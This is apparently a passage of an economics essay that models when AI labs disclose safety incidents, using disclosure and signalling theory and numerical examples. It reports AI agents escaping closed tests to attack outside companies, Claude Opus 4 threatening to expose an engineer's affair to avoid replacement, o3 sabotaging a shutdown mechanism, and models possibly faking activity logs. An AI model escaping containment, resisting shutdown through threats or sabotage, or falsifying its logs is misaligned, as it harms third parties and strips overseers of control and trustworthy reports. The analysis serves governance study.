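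Robert Verrecchia worked out the general case in 1983. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), gives the solution for firms whose values follow a bell curve. By that formula, a disclosure cost of about 0.8 standard deviations keeps half of all firms silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later paper by Verrecchia, which found that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it does them more harm.

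By disclosing an incident, a lab may help plaintiffs, show attackers where its defences are weak, or reveal to rivals how it trains and tests its models. In Verrecchia's model the cost of disclosure is the same for every firm, but legal costs are likely to rise with the severity of the incident, which gives labs a further reason to withhold the worst. Even with a disclosure cost, silence is still a bad sign, because everyone in the model knows that a silent lab has a record below the threshold, though not how far below.

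Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that firms disclose too much when disclosure is costly, and that governments should subsidise sales made without it. Part of the reason is that much of a good firm's gain from disclosing comes at the expense of firms that do not disclose, so the money spent on disclosure mostly shifts profits between firms. Jovanovic warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular the assumption that firms could not misrepresent their quality.

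A stronger objection applies to AI labs. An incident report can help other labs find the same flaw and help victims repair the damage. The lab that publishes is not paid for these benefits, so it may well disclose too little.

Reading reports also takes effort. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. No customer can read hundreds of millions of test transcripts, so a lab has to choose which cases to describe. A reader as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer would assume that the cases it left out were at least as bad as the worst one it described.

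### When the audience does not know what the lab knows

Customers of a silent lab may not be able to tell whether it is hiding an incident or has never found one. Milgrom's proof rules this problem out by assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops that assumption to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Managers can't be withholding such information to protect the business, because releasing it would not harm the business. Dye's explanation is that investors can't distinguish a firm that is withholding bad news from one that has no news.

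Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each lab learns its own quality with probability p and otherwise knows nothing. Disclosure is free, labs can't lie, and a lab that knows nothing can't prove it. The steps are:

1. If a lab of quality x discloses, the audience values it at x. If it stays silent, it gets the same value as every other silent lab. Call that value c. An informed lab therefore discloses if x is above c and stays silent if x is below c.
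2. There are two kinds of silent lab. A share 1 − p of all labs know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A share p × c know their quality and are hiding it, and their average quality is c/2.
3. The audience values a silent lab at the average of the whole silent group, so c = [(1 − p)/2 + pc²/2] / [(1 − p) + pc].
4. Multiplying out gives pc² + 2(1 − p)c − (1 − p) = 0.
5. The positive solution is c = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

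When p is 0.75, c is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. Out of 400 labs, about 300 know their quality. Of those, the 200 above 1/3 publish and the 100 below it keep quiet, as do the 100 labs that don't know their quality. Average quality is 1/6 among the labs that are hiding something and 1/2 among those that don't know, so the average for the whole silent group is 1/3, which equals c, as the solution requires.

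Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. According to Jiang, the cut-off in their version falls as firms become more likely to be informed. The table shows the results for the example above.

| Chance that a lab knows its quality (p) | Cut-off (c) | Share of all labs that stay silent | Share of silent labs that are hiding something |
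|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unravelling is complete only when p reaches 1. Even if 99% of labs know their own record, those in the bottom 9% can still stay silent. A lab can hide less by staying silent when the audience believes it is better informed, for example because its monitoring is visible or a rival has disclosed a fault both labs share.

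If quality stands for how reassuring the full facts of an incident would be, labs in the model publish their milder incidents and withhold their worst. With p at 0.75, the average quality is 2/3 for published incidents, 1/6 for hidden ones, and 1/2 for all incidents together. Anyone who judged the industry by its published incidents would think it safer than it is.

The audience is not fooled on average, because it marks down every silent lab. But the markdown is unfair to labs that really know nothing, which the audience values at 1/3 when their average quality is 1/2. Their total loss equals the hiding labs' total gain. An honest lab that has found nothing would therefore benefit from a way to prove it.

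*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) points out that the size of the markdown reveals the market's estimate of p, the probability that a firm is informed. If investors cut a silent firm's value from 1/2 to 1/3, they must think there is a 75% chance that it is informed. Once a lab has a share price, an analyst could in principle make the same calculation, though many other things move share prices.

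#### Testing the model against 2026

The prediction about mild and severe incidents is hard to test, because nobody outside a lab can count the incidents it has hidden. Google's seven-week silence seems to contradict the prediction. Google said the break-ins did no harm, so they look like the kind of incident that a lab in Dye's model would publish.

The likely explanation is that Google was not under suspicion. In the model, an admission helps a lab only if the truth is better than what the audience already believed. Jiang notes that firms disclose less when the market starts with a better opinion of them, because the market then values a silent firm more highly. In August 2026 Google was not among the labs known to have had break-ins, so admitting even a mild incident would have hurt its reputation. The labs that the public trusts most can therefore most easily stay silent, whether or not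 they deserve that trust.

Google's position changed when the Wall Street Journal got the story. Jung and Kwon considered a firm that withholds information until investors learn bad news from another source, then releases it because it shows that things are less bad than investors feared. If p is 0.75 and the audience learns from outside that a lab's quality is somewhere in the bottom half of the scale, the cut-off halves from 1/3 to 1/6. A lab of quality 1/4, which was better off silent before the news, is now better off publishing. Google's reassuring statement about Gemini fits this pattern.

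If OpenAI's agents did attack RubyGems, the model also helps to judge whether the company missed the attack or concealed it. With p at 0.75, half of all silent labs are hiding something. If outsiders then show that a silent lab had an incident bad enough to fall below the cut-off, the chance that it knew rises to 75%, because every lab with such an incident stays silent whether it knows or not. The 0.75 is only an example, and nobody has estimated p for OpenAI. The calculation also assumes that labs are as likely to detect bad incidents as mild ones. An AI model that fakes its activity logs could make the worst incidents harder to detect, and then a lab's claim that it did not know would be more plausible.

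*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* argues that unravelling generally fails when an audience is unsure what the speaker knows as well as what the facts are. This problem is likely to be worse for AI labs than for most companies. A company normally knows its own sales figures, but in 2026 several labs went months without knowing that their models had attacked someone.

### When the audience is too trusting

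Unravelling can fail even when everyone knows that the lab is informed, if people don't treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The other, the receiver, then guesses the number. The sender earns more for a higher guess, and the receiver earns more for a more accurate one. Disclosure is free, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen the number. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

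In practice, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, so it was sensible for those senders to keep quiet.

A small amount of naivety can have a large effect. On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose that every lab knows its quality but a share n of the audience treats a silent lab as average, at 1/2. The rest reason correctly and value it at c/2. If the lab's overall value is the average across the audience, then c = n/2 + (1 − n)c/2, which gives c = n/(1 + n). The cut-off c is 1/3 when half of the audience is naive and 1/6 when a fifth is.

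The cut-off of 1/3 is the same as in the example where a quarter of labs knew nothing and the whole audience was rational. An outsider who saw only which incidents labs published could not tell whether ignorance among labs or naivety in the audience explained the silence. The remedies differ, because better monitoring would help with ignorance, while a naive audience needs to learn what silence has meant in the past.

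That is hard to learn from experience with AI labs, because customers usually never find out what a silent lab was hiding, whereas players in the experiment can find out the secret number after each round. The experiment may still exaggerate the problem for some audiences, since regulators and large investors have more at stake than players in a short game and can hire people to question a lab's silence.

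### The choice not to look

So far p has been a fixed number, but a lab can influence it by deciding how many transcripts to keep and how many to search. If people can blame a lab only for what it knows, searching is risky because it can uncover an incident. The reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU add to this risk because they start only once the lab learns of an incident.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose can make the problem worse. They considered a seller who can test a product in secret and cannot prove that no test took place. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller has good reason to test, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. On the scale from 0 to 1, a lab that everyone believes to be ignorant gets 1/2 without a test. If it tests secretly, it gets its true quality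 when that is above 1/2 and 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 5/8. Buyers work this out, so they stop believing claims of ignorance and treat silence as a bad result. If testing is cheap enough, the seller then tests and discloses.

Now suppose that the law requires sellers to publish every result they have, and that they obey it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has no results, so they value its product at 1/2. A seller that tests also gets 1/2 on average, because it must publish bad results as well as good ones. If testing costs anything, the seller does better not to test.

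Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) argues that sellers may spend too much on acquiring information if they can hide bad results, and that a duty to disclose removes this excess. This is less of a concern for safety incidents. Labs are more likely to investigate these too little than too much from society's point of view, because an investigation can stop a continuing attack or reveal a flaw that other labs share.

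A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied the argument to dangerous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms have to share it. But firms gather more knowledge when they may keep quiet about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The same is true if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does regardless of fault, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Because consumers know they will receive compensation, news about risks does not change what they will pay, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it.

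A lab that must publish any serious incident it finds may still have reason to search its logs. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that they contain one. Publishing the incident would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, so searching has an expected cost of $10 million. If the lab does not search, it pays $100 million, but only if there is an incident and an outsider traces it. Searching is then cheaper if the chance of an outsider tracing an incident is above one half. If courts and customers are lenient with a lab that did not know, and it pays only $60 million, that chance has to be above five-sixths. A lab therefore has more reason to search when outsiders are good at tracing incidents and when ignorance does little to reduce what it would pay.

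In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, managers choose how likely they are to learn their firm's value early. Those with the least precise forecasts disclose most often, to partly offset the uncertainty, but investors still charge their firms the most for capital. So a lab that discloses often may not understand its own models well.

#### Why Anthropic searched

The theory of deliberate ignorance does not easily explain Anthropic's log review in July 2026. No outsider had publicly connected the company to an attack, so it could have left its logs unsearched, but it searched them and published what it found.

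Self-interest can explain some of this. Nothing obliged Anthropic to publish the results, so in Matthews and Postlewaite's terms it could search and still withhold bad news. OpenAI's admission two days earlier had also made customers more likely to suspect other labs of something as bad. Compared with what they suspected, incidents in which the models had not needed to break out may have been fairly good news. There was also a risk that Irregular, which had built the tests, would find the fault on its own.

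Anthropic may equally have wanted to stop any ongoing harm. It halted hacking tests immediately, which fits that motive, but a lab worried about being traced might have done the same. The July review therefore cannot show which motive was stronger.

The September post is harder to explain as an effort to look good, because a lab that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to let the more comforting July account stand. But METR had by then agreed to investigate independently, so Anthropic could expect outsiders to examine the same evidence.

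The two posts also made it harder for Anthropic to claim ignorance of a serious incident in any of the roughly 481 million transcripts it told the public it had checked. A lab that has never announced a search can still claim ignorance.

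## When one lab's disclosure leads others to disclose

Admissions tend to come in clusters. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and within 15 days Anthropic, AISI and Meta had made admissions too. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives older examples. When Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements. Waste companies followed Chambers Development in writing down the value of their disposal arrangements. Several insurers disclosed, one after another, what they might owe after hurricanes and earthquakes.

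A series of admissions like this does not prove that one caused the next. The insurers had all been through the same disasters, and four AI labs had used the same badly configured tests.

A lab's admission could lead a rival to disclose in at least five ways. Customers may become suspicious of labs that are still silent. The rival may search its own records and find something. Journalists and researchers may be more likely to expose it. Admitting an incident may be less embarrassing once others have done so. And a detailed report may set a standard that later reports have to meet.

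### Suspicion of silent labs

An admission can convince customers that other labs also know of incidents. In the earlier example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and a lab that knows its record publishes it only if its quality is above a cut-off. If customers raise their estimate of the chance that a lab knows its record from 75% to 99%, the cut-off falls from 0.33 to 0.09. Out of every 100 labs that know their record, the number staying silent falls from 33 to 9. The 24 that start publishing have an average quality of 0.21, compared with 0.67 for those that already published. Labs that disclose because customers have become more suspicious should therefore reveal worse incidents than the ones already public.

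*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) describes a model by Dye and Sridharan in which each of several firms may have private information and can disclose it in either of two periods. If one firm has information, the others are more likely to have some too, though what one firm knows is unrelated to what the others know. When more firms disclose in the first period, investors think it more likely that the silent firms have bad news, so more firms disclose in the second.

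Suppose, for example, that several labs share a supplier, and there is an even chance that the supplier has found a fault in its tests. If it has, 90% of these labs know their own record, and otherwise 10% do. Assume also that labs don't plan ahead and that nobody draws conclusions from other labs' silence.

| Labs that have admitted an incident | Chance that another lab knows its record | Cut-off for that lab |
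|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.24 |

The first admission creates most of the pressure on other labs to disclose. A lab that has stayed silent through two or three admissions will feel little extra pressure from the next one.

Silent firms did start disclosing in one historical case. In *Learning to Disclose*, Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) studied American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when a newspaper started a quarterly supplement in which the companies could publish their earnings. A quarter of them withheld their earnings from the first supplement. Almost all of these began to disclose within the next couple of issues, and the better performers among them disclosed first. Investors could easily see each quarter which companies were missing. AI labs have no such regular publication, so customers may not notice that a lab has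 disclosed nothing.

#### When bad news about one lab is bad news about all

Dye and Sridharan assumed that firms learn things at related times. Acharya and colleagues instead assumed that firms learn things at unrelated times but that what they learn is related, so bad news about the industry makes bad news about each firm more likely.

Bad news from outside lowers the cut-off, but Acharya and colleagues showed that this alone need not lead more firms to disclose. In the earlier example, 75% of labs know their record. If a rival's admission convinces everyone that all labs are in the bottom half of the scale, the cut-off halves from 1/3 to 1/6. But the labs' real quality is also lower than people had thought, so a third of the informed labs are still below the cut-off and disclosure is no more common than before.

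The result changes if labs had a chance to speak before the news. Informed labs above 1/3 have then already published, and those still silent are between 0 and 1/3. When the bad news arrives, those between 1/6 and 1/3 publish immediately. Good news about the industry raises the value of a silent lab, so it gives them no reason to speak. In this model only bad announcements cluster, whereas in Dye and Sridharan's model good ones do too.

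A firm can't take a disclosure back, so by publishing early it also gives up the chance that good industry news will raise its value further. Firms therefore wait longer than the simple cut-off implies. If they know when outside news is due, they stop disclosing voluntarily just before it, which Acharya calls an "information blackout". A lab that expects an outside investigator's report next week has a similar reason to wait.

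### Searching for the same fault

Anthropic's log review in July 2026 is the clearest case of one lab's admission leading a rival to check for similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet from a closed test, Anthropic searched its logs for evidence that its own models had done the same.

Anthropic's findings led Irregular, a supplier, to warn the other three labs. OpenAI's admission therefore led, through its rival Anthropic and then Irregular, to the discovery of another incident at OpenAI.

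A rival's admission can make a search worthwhile for a lab by raising its estimate of the chance that it will find an incident. Suppose a search costs $2 million and, as in the earlier example, a lab loses $50 million if it publishes an incident and $100 million if outsiders trace one it never looked for. If outsiders trace 60% of incidents, not looking costs an average of $60 million per incident, so finding and publishing one saves an average of $10 million. The search is then worth its cost if the chance of finding an incident is above 20%. A lab that put the chance at 5% would not search unless something raised its estimate, such as a rival's admission that persuaded it the chance was 30%.

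If a rival's admission prompted a lab to search for similar incidents, the lab should have detected the ones it discloses after that admission, and they should resemble the rival's. For example, a search for hacking tests run with an open internet connection would not find a false tip to the police. A run of similar admissions can therefore make the industry's problems look narrower than they are.

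### The risk of exposure

Suppose a lab suffers 5 units of harm if it admits an incident and 20 if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is q, staying silent does 20q units of harm on average. The lab does better to admit the incident if q is above 5/20, or 25%.

A rival's admission can raise q by showing reporters what to look for and whom to ask. Each outsider who knows about the incident also raises it. If each has an independent 8% chance of talking, three outsiders make the chance of exposure 22% and four make it 28%, which is enough to change the decision. After Google contacted the three companies that Gemini had broken into, at least four outsiders knew, counting Irregular. Constantin notes TNW's August report that a single testing company was behind incidents at three labs. This gave reporters a reason to ask about the testing company's other customers.

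Google still said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. On this calculation, it must have thought that exposure was unlikely or would do little more harm than an admission. If the harm from exposure is 6 instead of 20, a lab should disclose only when the chance of exposure is above 83%.

Google's public reasons suggest that it expected exposure to do it little harm. According to Senjo (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, Google pointed to the lack of damage and likened the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. People who find flaws this way usually report them privately, which supports Google's case for silence. But these three companies had not invited Gemini to look for flaws, as a company with a bug bounty invites outsiders to do.

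Reporters also usually ask for comment before they publish. If a lab can get its explanation into the same article, the harm from exposure may fall from 20 to 10, which doubles the threshold to 50%. Waiting for the reporter's call can then be less harmful to the lab than disclosing first. A lab that waits is likely to make a short, last-minute statement covering only what the reporter already has. A lab that expects exposure and wants to disclose first should publish sooner and say more.

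### Sharing the blame

An incident is more embarrassing for a lab if no other lab has had one. Suppose that half of all labs are careless, and that in a given year 40% of careless labs and 10% of careful ones cause an incident. If a lab admits to an incident it caused, there is an 80% chance that the lab is careless. If the incident came from a supplier's fault that would have affected any lab, it is no evidence of carelessness, and the chance stays at 50%. A lab therefore gains by disclosing at the same time as others and by stressing what the incidents have in common.

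*Within-industry timing of earnings warnings* (Tse and Tucker, 2010) tested whether companies warn investors of disappointing earnings sooner once their competitors have done so. Tse and Tucker expected this because the shortfall would then look less like the managers' own fault. They used duration analysis to estimate how likely a firm that had not yet warned was to do so at each point in time, and whether a competitor's warning changed that likelihood. Firms did speed up their warnings after their competitors issued theirs. After testing other explanations, such as shocks that hit a whole industry at once, Tse and Tucker concluded that the main cause was herding.

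*Peer performance and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings recognition* also finds that managers disclose bad news promptly when their competitors are doing badly, but disputes the motive, attributing this to demands from investors. If that is right, a rival's admission encourages disclosure by prompting investors to ask questions, and a lab whose investors don't ask will feel little pressure to disclose.

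Seo (2021), in *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*, found that disclosures by other companies in an industry lead a firm to make its own. The effect was stronger for firms that depended more on outside finance and for firms that faced more strategic uncertainty. Seo took the second result as a sign that competitors' disclosures help managers understand their own position. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on outside investors much more than Google and Meta do, and they published their own accounts while Google and Meta answered reporters. This pattern is consistent with Seo's result on outside finance, though four companies are too few to confirm it.

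Firms that disclose together may just be reacting to the same conditions. To account for this, Matsumoto, Serfling and Shaikh (2017) used instrumental variables in *Geographic Peer Effects in Management Earnings Forecasts*, a study of companies in the same area. This technique isolates changes in neighbours' behaviour whose causes should not affect the firm directly. They concluded that a firm's decision to publish an earnings forecast depends on how many of its neighbours publish one.

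A company has to report its earnings soon anyway, so an earnings warning only releases the news earlier. But an AI incident may never become public, so a lab that doesn't disclose when others do can stay silent indefinitely. The studies of earnings warnings are therefore better evidence about when firms disclose than about whether they do.

### A standard of detail

Once one lab publishes a detailed report, readers know what a lab can disclose, and they can treat a gap in a rival's report the same way as silence. If one lab says how many test runs it searched and a rival gives only its number of incidents, a sceptical reader will suspect that the rival searched very little or has a high incident rate.

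There were signs in July 2026 that one disclosure was leading to another. OpenAI, under pressure to match Hugging Face's long report, announced an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research. A day later, Anthropic wrote that it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. It also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which its model had built a malicious software package. OpenAI's announcement may have had little influence on Anthropic, which could already have been talking to METR.

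The standard of detail did not last. OpenAI, Meta and Google all gave short accounts of their incidents in Irregular's tests. Such a standard may influence only labs that have already decided to write a report. It could even discourage a lab from writing one, because readers are more likely to compare Anthropic's long post with a thin report than with a sentence in a newspaper.

### Why an admission can keep rivals quiet

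strategy+business' *Understanding the Ricochet Effect of Bad News* explains that bad news about one company often lowers its rivals' share prices, because investors know that companies in an industry use similar technology and face similar conditions. Rivals therefore have a reason to distance themselves from a company that admits to an incident.

*Using Sales Forecasts to Reveal Management's Private Information about Product Quality* found that companies issued more favourable sales forecasts after a close competitor recalled a product, especially if the recall was severe or competition was intense. The forecasts limited the damage to the companies' own share prices and helped them take market share from the competitor.

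Anthropic's July post was milder than that, but it listed ways its own incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's. A lab that expects its rivals to make such comparisons has less reason to disclose its incidents first.

The first lab to disclose may also take most of the blame. Suppose the harm to a lab is 8 if it discloses first, 4 if it discloses after a rival, and 20 if it stays quiet and is exposed. It will then disclose first only if the chance of exposure is above 40%, but will follow a rival if the chance is above 20%. If the chance is 30%, two labs can both stay quiet until an outside event forces one to disclose, even though each would disclose as soon as the other did. In July 2026 that event was Hugging Face's notice, which left OpenAI with little choice but to disclose.

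Researchers disagree about whether openness brings a penalty. Rees and Twedt (2010), in *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts*, describe a 1995 study by Kasznik and Lev of firms with very disappointing earnings. Share prices reacted significantly more negatively at firms that had warned investors than at similar firms that had kept quiet. Tucker (2007), in *Is openness penalized*, suspected that the firms that warned had more bad news of other kinds. After correcting for this with a statistical model of which firms choose to warn, Tucker found the penalty disappeared.

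The same problem would affect any comparison between OpenAI and Google. OpenAI disclosed first and faced weeks of criticism, while Google faced none over its own incidents in August. But OpenAI had a much more serious incident to admit, so the criticism is weak evidence of a penalty for disclosing first.

#### Claude Opus 4 in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4, which raised the fear that a bad reception would discourage other labs from being as open. In one fictional scenario, the model was given information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it frequently threatened to reveal the affair. In another, it reported to the authorities that it was being used unethically. Nobody was in danger, so these were not safety incidents, but publishing such results risks a lab's reputation much as disclosing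 an incident does.

Alarming headlines followed, and many people on social media criticised Anthropic, some saying the results made users distrust the model and the company. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought other companies would probably become less forthcoming to avoid a similar backlash. Anthropic hoped for the opposite. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on its AI platform, had told Goldman that the company wanted to pressure all labs in what it called a "race to the top".

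OpenAI and Google had already shown reluctance to disclose. In March, Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the document "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document, saying it was not a frontier model. Both decisions came before the backlash against Anthropic, so the backlash can't have caused them. In May, OpenAI also launched a public page of safety test results, at about the same time as Anthropic's report and probably too soon to be a response to it.

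A lab that stayed silent still risked exposure by outsiders. Palisade Research, an outside research firm, reported the same month that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Outsiders can run such tests on any model they have access to. They are much less likely to discover an incident recorded only in a lab's own logs, so Goldman's worry applies more strongly to incidents than to test results.

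Rivals' behaviour afterwards was mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI made the first of the July 2026 admissions, though under pressure from events. Google kept quiet for seven weeks, the kind of behaviour Goldman feared. But it gave a different reason, and nothing connects its decision to the reception of Claude Opus 4.

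### The four labs with the same fault

Irregular's faulty tests allow a rough check of these explanations, because all four labs knew about their incidents by the end of July 2026.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content | Labs it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of silent labs | soon after the first admissions | worse incidents than those already public | OpenAI and perhaps Meta, on timing only |
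| Search | detection follows a rival's admission | incidents similar to the rival's | Anthropic |
| Exposure | when outsiders are about to publish, or just after | little beyond what is coming out anyway | Meta and Google, perhaps OpenAI |
| Shared blame | close behind other labs | emphasis on a common cause | OpenAI and Meta |
| Standard of detail | no clear prediction | at least as full as earlier reports | Anthropic |

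The best evidence is that one lab's disclosure leads another to search for incidents, because Anthropic gave OpenAI's disclosure as its reason for looking. Anthropic's search explains when the other three labs learned of their incidents, but not when they told the public.

The model of Acharya and colleagues explains little about the admissions of early August. In their model, bad news about the industry, such as OpenAI's disclosure, makes disclosure more common only if other labs are already hiding bad news of their own. There is no sign that any of the four labs knew about its incidents in Irregular's tests before Anthropic's search. The admissions may have clustered largely because the labs learned of the fault within days of each other, like the insurers after a hurricane.

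From late July, Google did have unpublished bad news, and its silence is the strongest evidence against several of the explanations. Three other labs had admitted similar incidents by 5 August, so suspicion should have been high and joining them should have caused little embarrassment. When Google confirmed its incidents, it was one of the only labs that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It confirmed them only when a newspaper had the story, as the exposure calculation predicts for a lab that expects exposure to do it little harm.

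But customers may never have suspected Google. They could not know that Irregular had warned it, because Irregular did not publicly confirm until September that the four labs' incidents had one cause. If that is why Google felt no pressure, suspicion pushes labs to disclose only when outsiders can tell which labs share a fault. In any case, suspicion does not fit well with the severity of the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious and came first, while Google's incidents were mild by its own account and came last.

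The timing of OpenAI's second admission doesn't show which explanation is right. By 4 August, Anthropic had already made its disclosure, and AISI was about to publish a report that involved an OpenAI model. The explanations based on suspicion, exposure and shared blame all predict an admission at about that time. But OpenAI may just have needed that long to write its post, since Anthropic had taken at least as long with no outside deadline.

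Meta's case is almost as unclear. The Information's story is enough to explain why Meta spoke on 5 August. But Meta also blamed Irregular and compared its incident to those at other labs, as a company trying to share the blame would. Internal evidence, such as the date Meta began drafting a statement, could show whether it had planned to speak before the reporters called.

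## What makes an admission a costly signal

Pressure from rivals can explain why a lab admits an incident, but customers still have to decide whether to believe the admission, and they can't directly observe how careful the lab is. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, because they often learn how productive someone is only after hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education can solve the employers' problem even if it teaches applicants nothing useful. The same reasoning shows when an admission is evidence that a lab is careful.

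### Spence's condition

In Spence's main example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the others y/2, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker would have 2 − y* left after getting the education and has 1 without it, so goes without if y* is above 1.
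- A more productive worker would have 2 − y*/2 left, so gets the education if y* is below 2.

If y* is 1.5, the education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can tell the two groups apart. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both groups make the same choice, so employers learn nothing from it.

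A signal can reveal a hidden quality only if it costs less for people who have more of that quality. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. Spence adds that this condition is not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter less productive workers, and three would cost too much for anyone.

A costly signal is an act that shows a lab is careful because the act would cost a careless lab more. Suppose being believed careful is worth 10 to a lab. Fully disclosing an incident costs a careful lab 4, mostly in bad press and lawyers' fees. It costs a careless lab 14, because a full account would include the warnings it ignored and the faults it has not fixed. The careful lab gains 6 by disclosing, while the careless lab would lose 4 and so stays silent. The audience can therefore conclude that a lab that discloses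 is careful.

### Why a painful admission can prove nothing

An admission can distinguish careful labs from careless ones only if the value of being believed lies between what disclosure costs each kind of lab. A high cost alone does not make an admission credible. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to every lab. If disclosure cost every lab 8, careful and careless labs would both gain 2 by disclosing, and the audience could not tell them apart. If it cost every lab 12, none would disclose.

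An admission can even damage customers' confidence in careful labs more than in careless ones. In an earlier example, 40% of careless labs and 10% of careful ones cause an incident in a given year. If customers start out 90% sure that a lab is careful, an admission lowers their confidence to 69%, a loss of 21 percentage points. If they start out only 20% sure, it lowers their confidence to 6%, a loss of 14 points. If careful labs are usually the more trusted ones, the prospect of losing confidence is a stronger deterrent to disclosure for them than for careless labs.

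An act can also be good evidence of one quality but poor evidence of another, as Spence notes about education and different kinds of job. A lab with well-organised logs can open them to outsiders with little effort. Doing so suggests that the lab monitors its models well, but the models may still behave badly.

### Cheap talk, proof and lies

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check, such as a lab's assurance that it takes safety seriously. It can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed sender using cheap talk tells the audience only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

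Suppose the severity of an incident is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the audience's alarm equals the severity it expects. The lab wants some alarm, so that customers take precautions, but 0.1 less than the severity warrants. If the lab reported exact figures, it would understate them and the audience would stop believing them. It can still be believed if it only calls incidents below 0.7 "minor" and the rest "serious". The audience then responds to "minor" with alarm of 0.35 and to "serious" with 0.85. A lab with an incident of exactly 0.7 is indifferent between the two words, because it wants alarm of 0.6, which is halfway between those responses. Labs with milder incidents prefer "minor" and labs with worse ones prefer "serious", so none has a reason to lie.

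Even so, "minor" covers 70% of incidents in this example. If the lab wanted alarm to be at least 0.25 lower, the audience could learn nothing from either word.

At the extremes, cheap talk can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, and it is worthless if their interests are directly opposed, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A lab that privately warns another lab about a shared fault is close to the first case, since neither wants the fault to continue. A lab that assures investors of its safety just before selling them shares is closer to the second.

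Cheap talk differs from the disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom studied, in which a firm can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a range, between which lying is possible but penalized. Most incident reports fall in between, because outsiders can check parts of them and a lab caught lying suffers for it later.

In the example, disclosure costs a careless lab 14 only if it has to tell the whole story. If it could publish a cleaned-up report that looked complete, disclosure might cost it only 4, the same as a careful lab. The average penalty for lying would then have to exceed 6 to deter the careless lab. A 10% chance of being caught and losing 30 adds an average penalty of only 3, so the lab would still lie, but a 30% chance adds 9, which would deter it.

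A lab may also tell the truth about one incident in order to be believed about the next. Spence left this incentive out of his model because he assumed that job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for truthful reporting, but labs publish repeatedly. The incentive is weak if outsiders seldom find out which reports were false.

### When an admission advertises the model

An alarming incident can also advertise how powerful a lab's model is. Suppose this advertising is worth 6 to each lab. The net cost of disclosure falls to −2 for the careful lab and 8 for the careless one. Both are below 10, so both labs disclose, and disclosure no longer shows which lab is careful. The careless lab's cost is still 10 higher, but that is not enough to keep it silent. Spence noted the same problem with education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone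 invests heavily in it.

Now suppose the audience believes a disclosure only if the lab also gives outsiders access to its records. Giving access costs the careful lab 1 in staff time and the careless lab 5, because the outsiders are likely to find things the careless lab wanted to hide. Net costs become −1 and 13, so the labs separate again.

| What disclosure involves | Net cost to careful lab | Net cost to careless lab | Careful lab's gain if believed | Careless lab's gain if believed | Who discloses |
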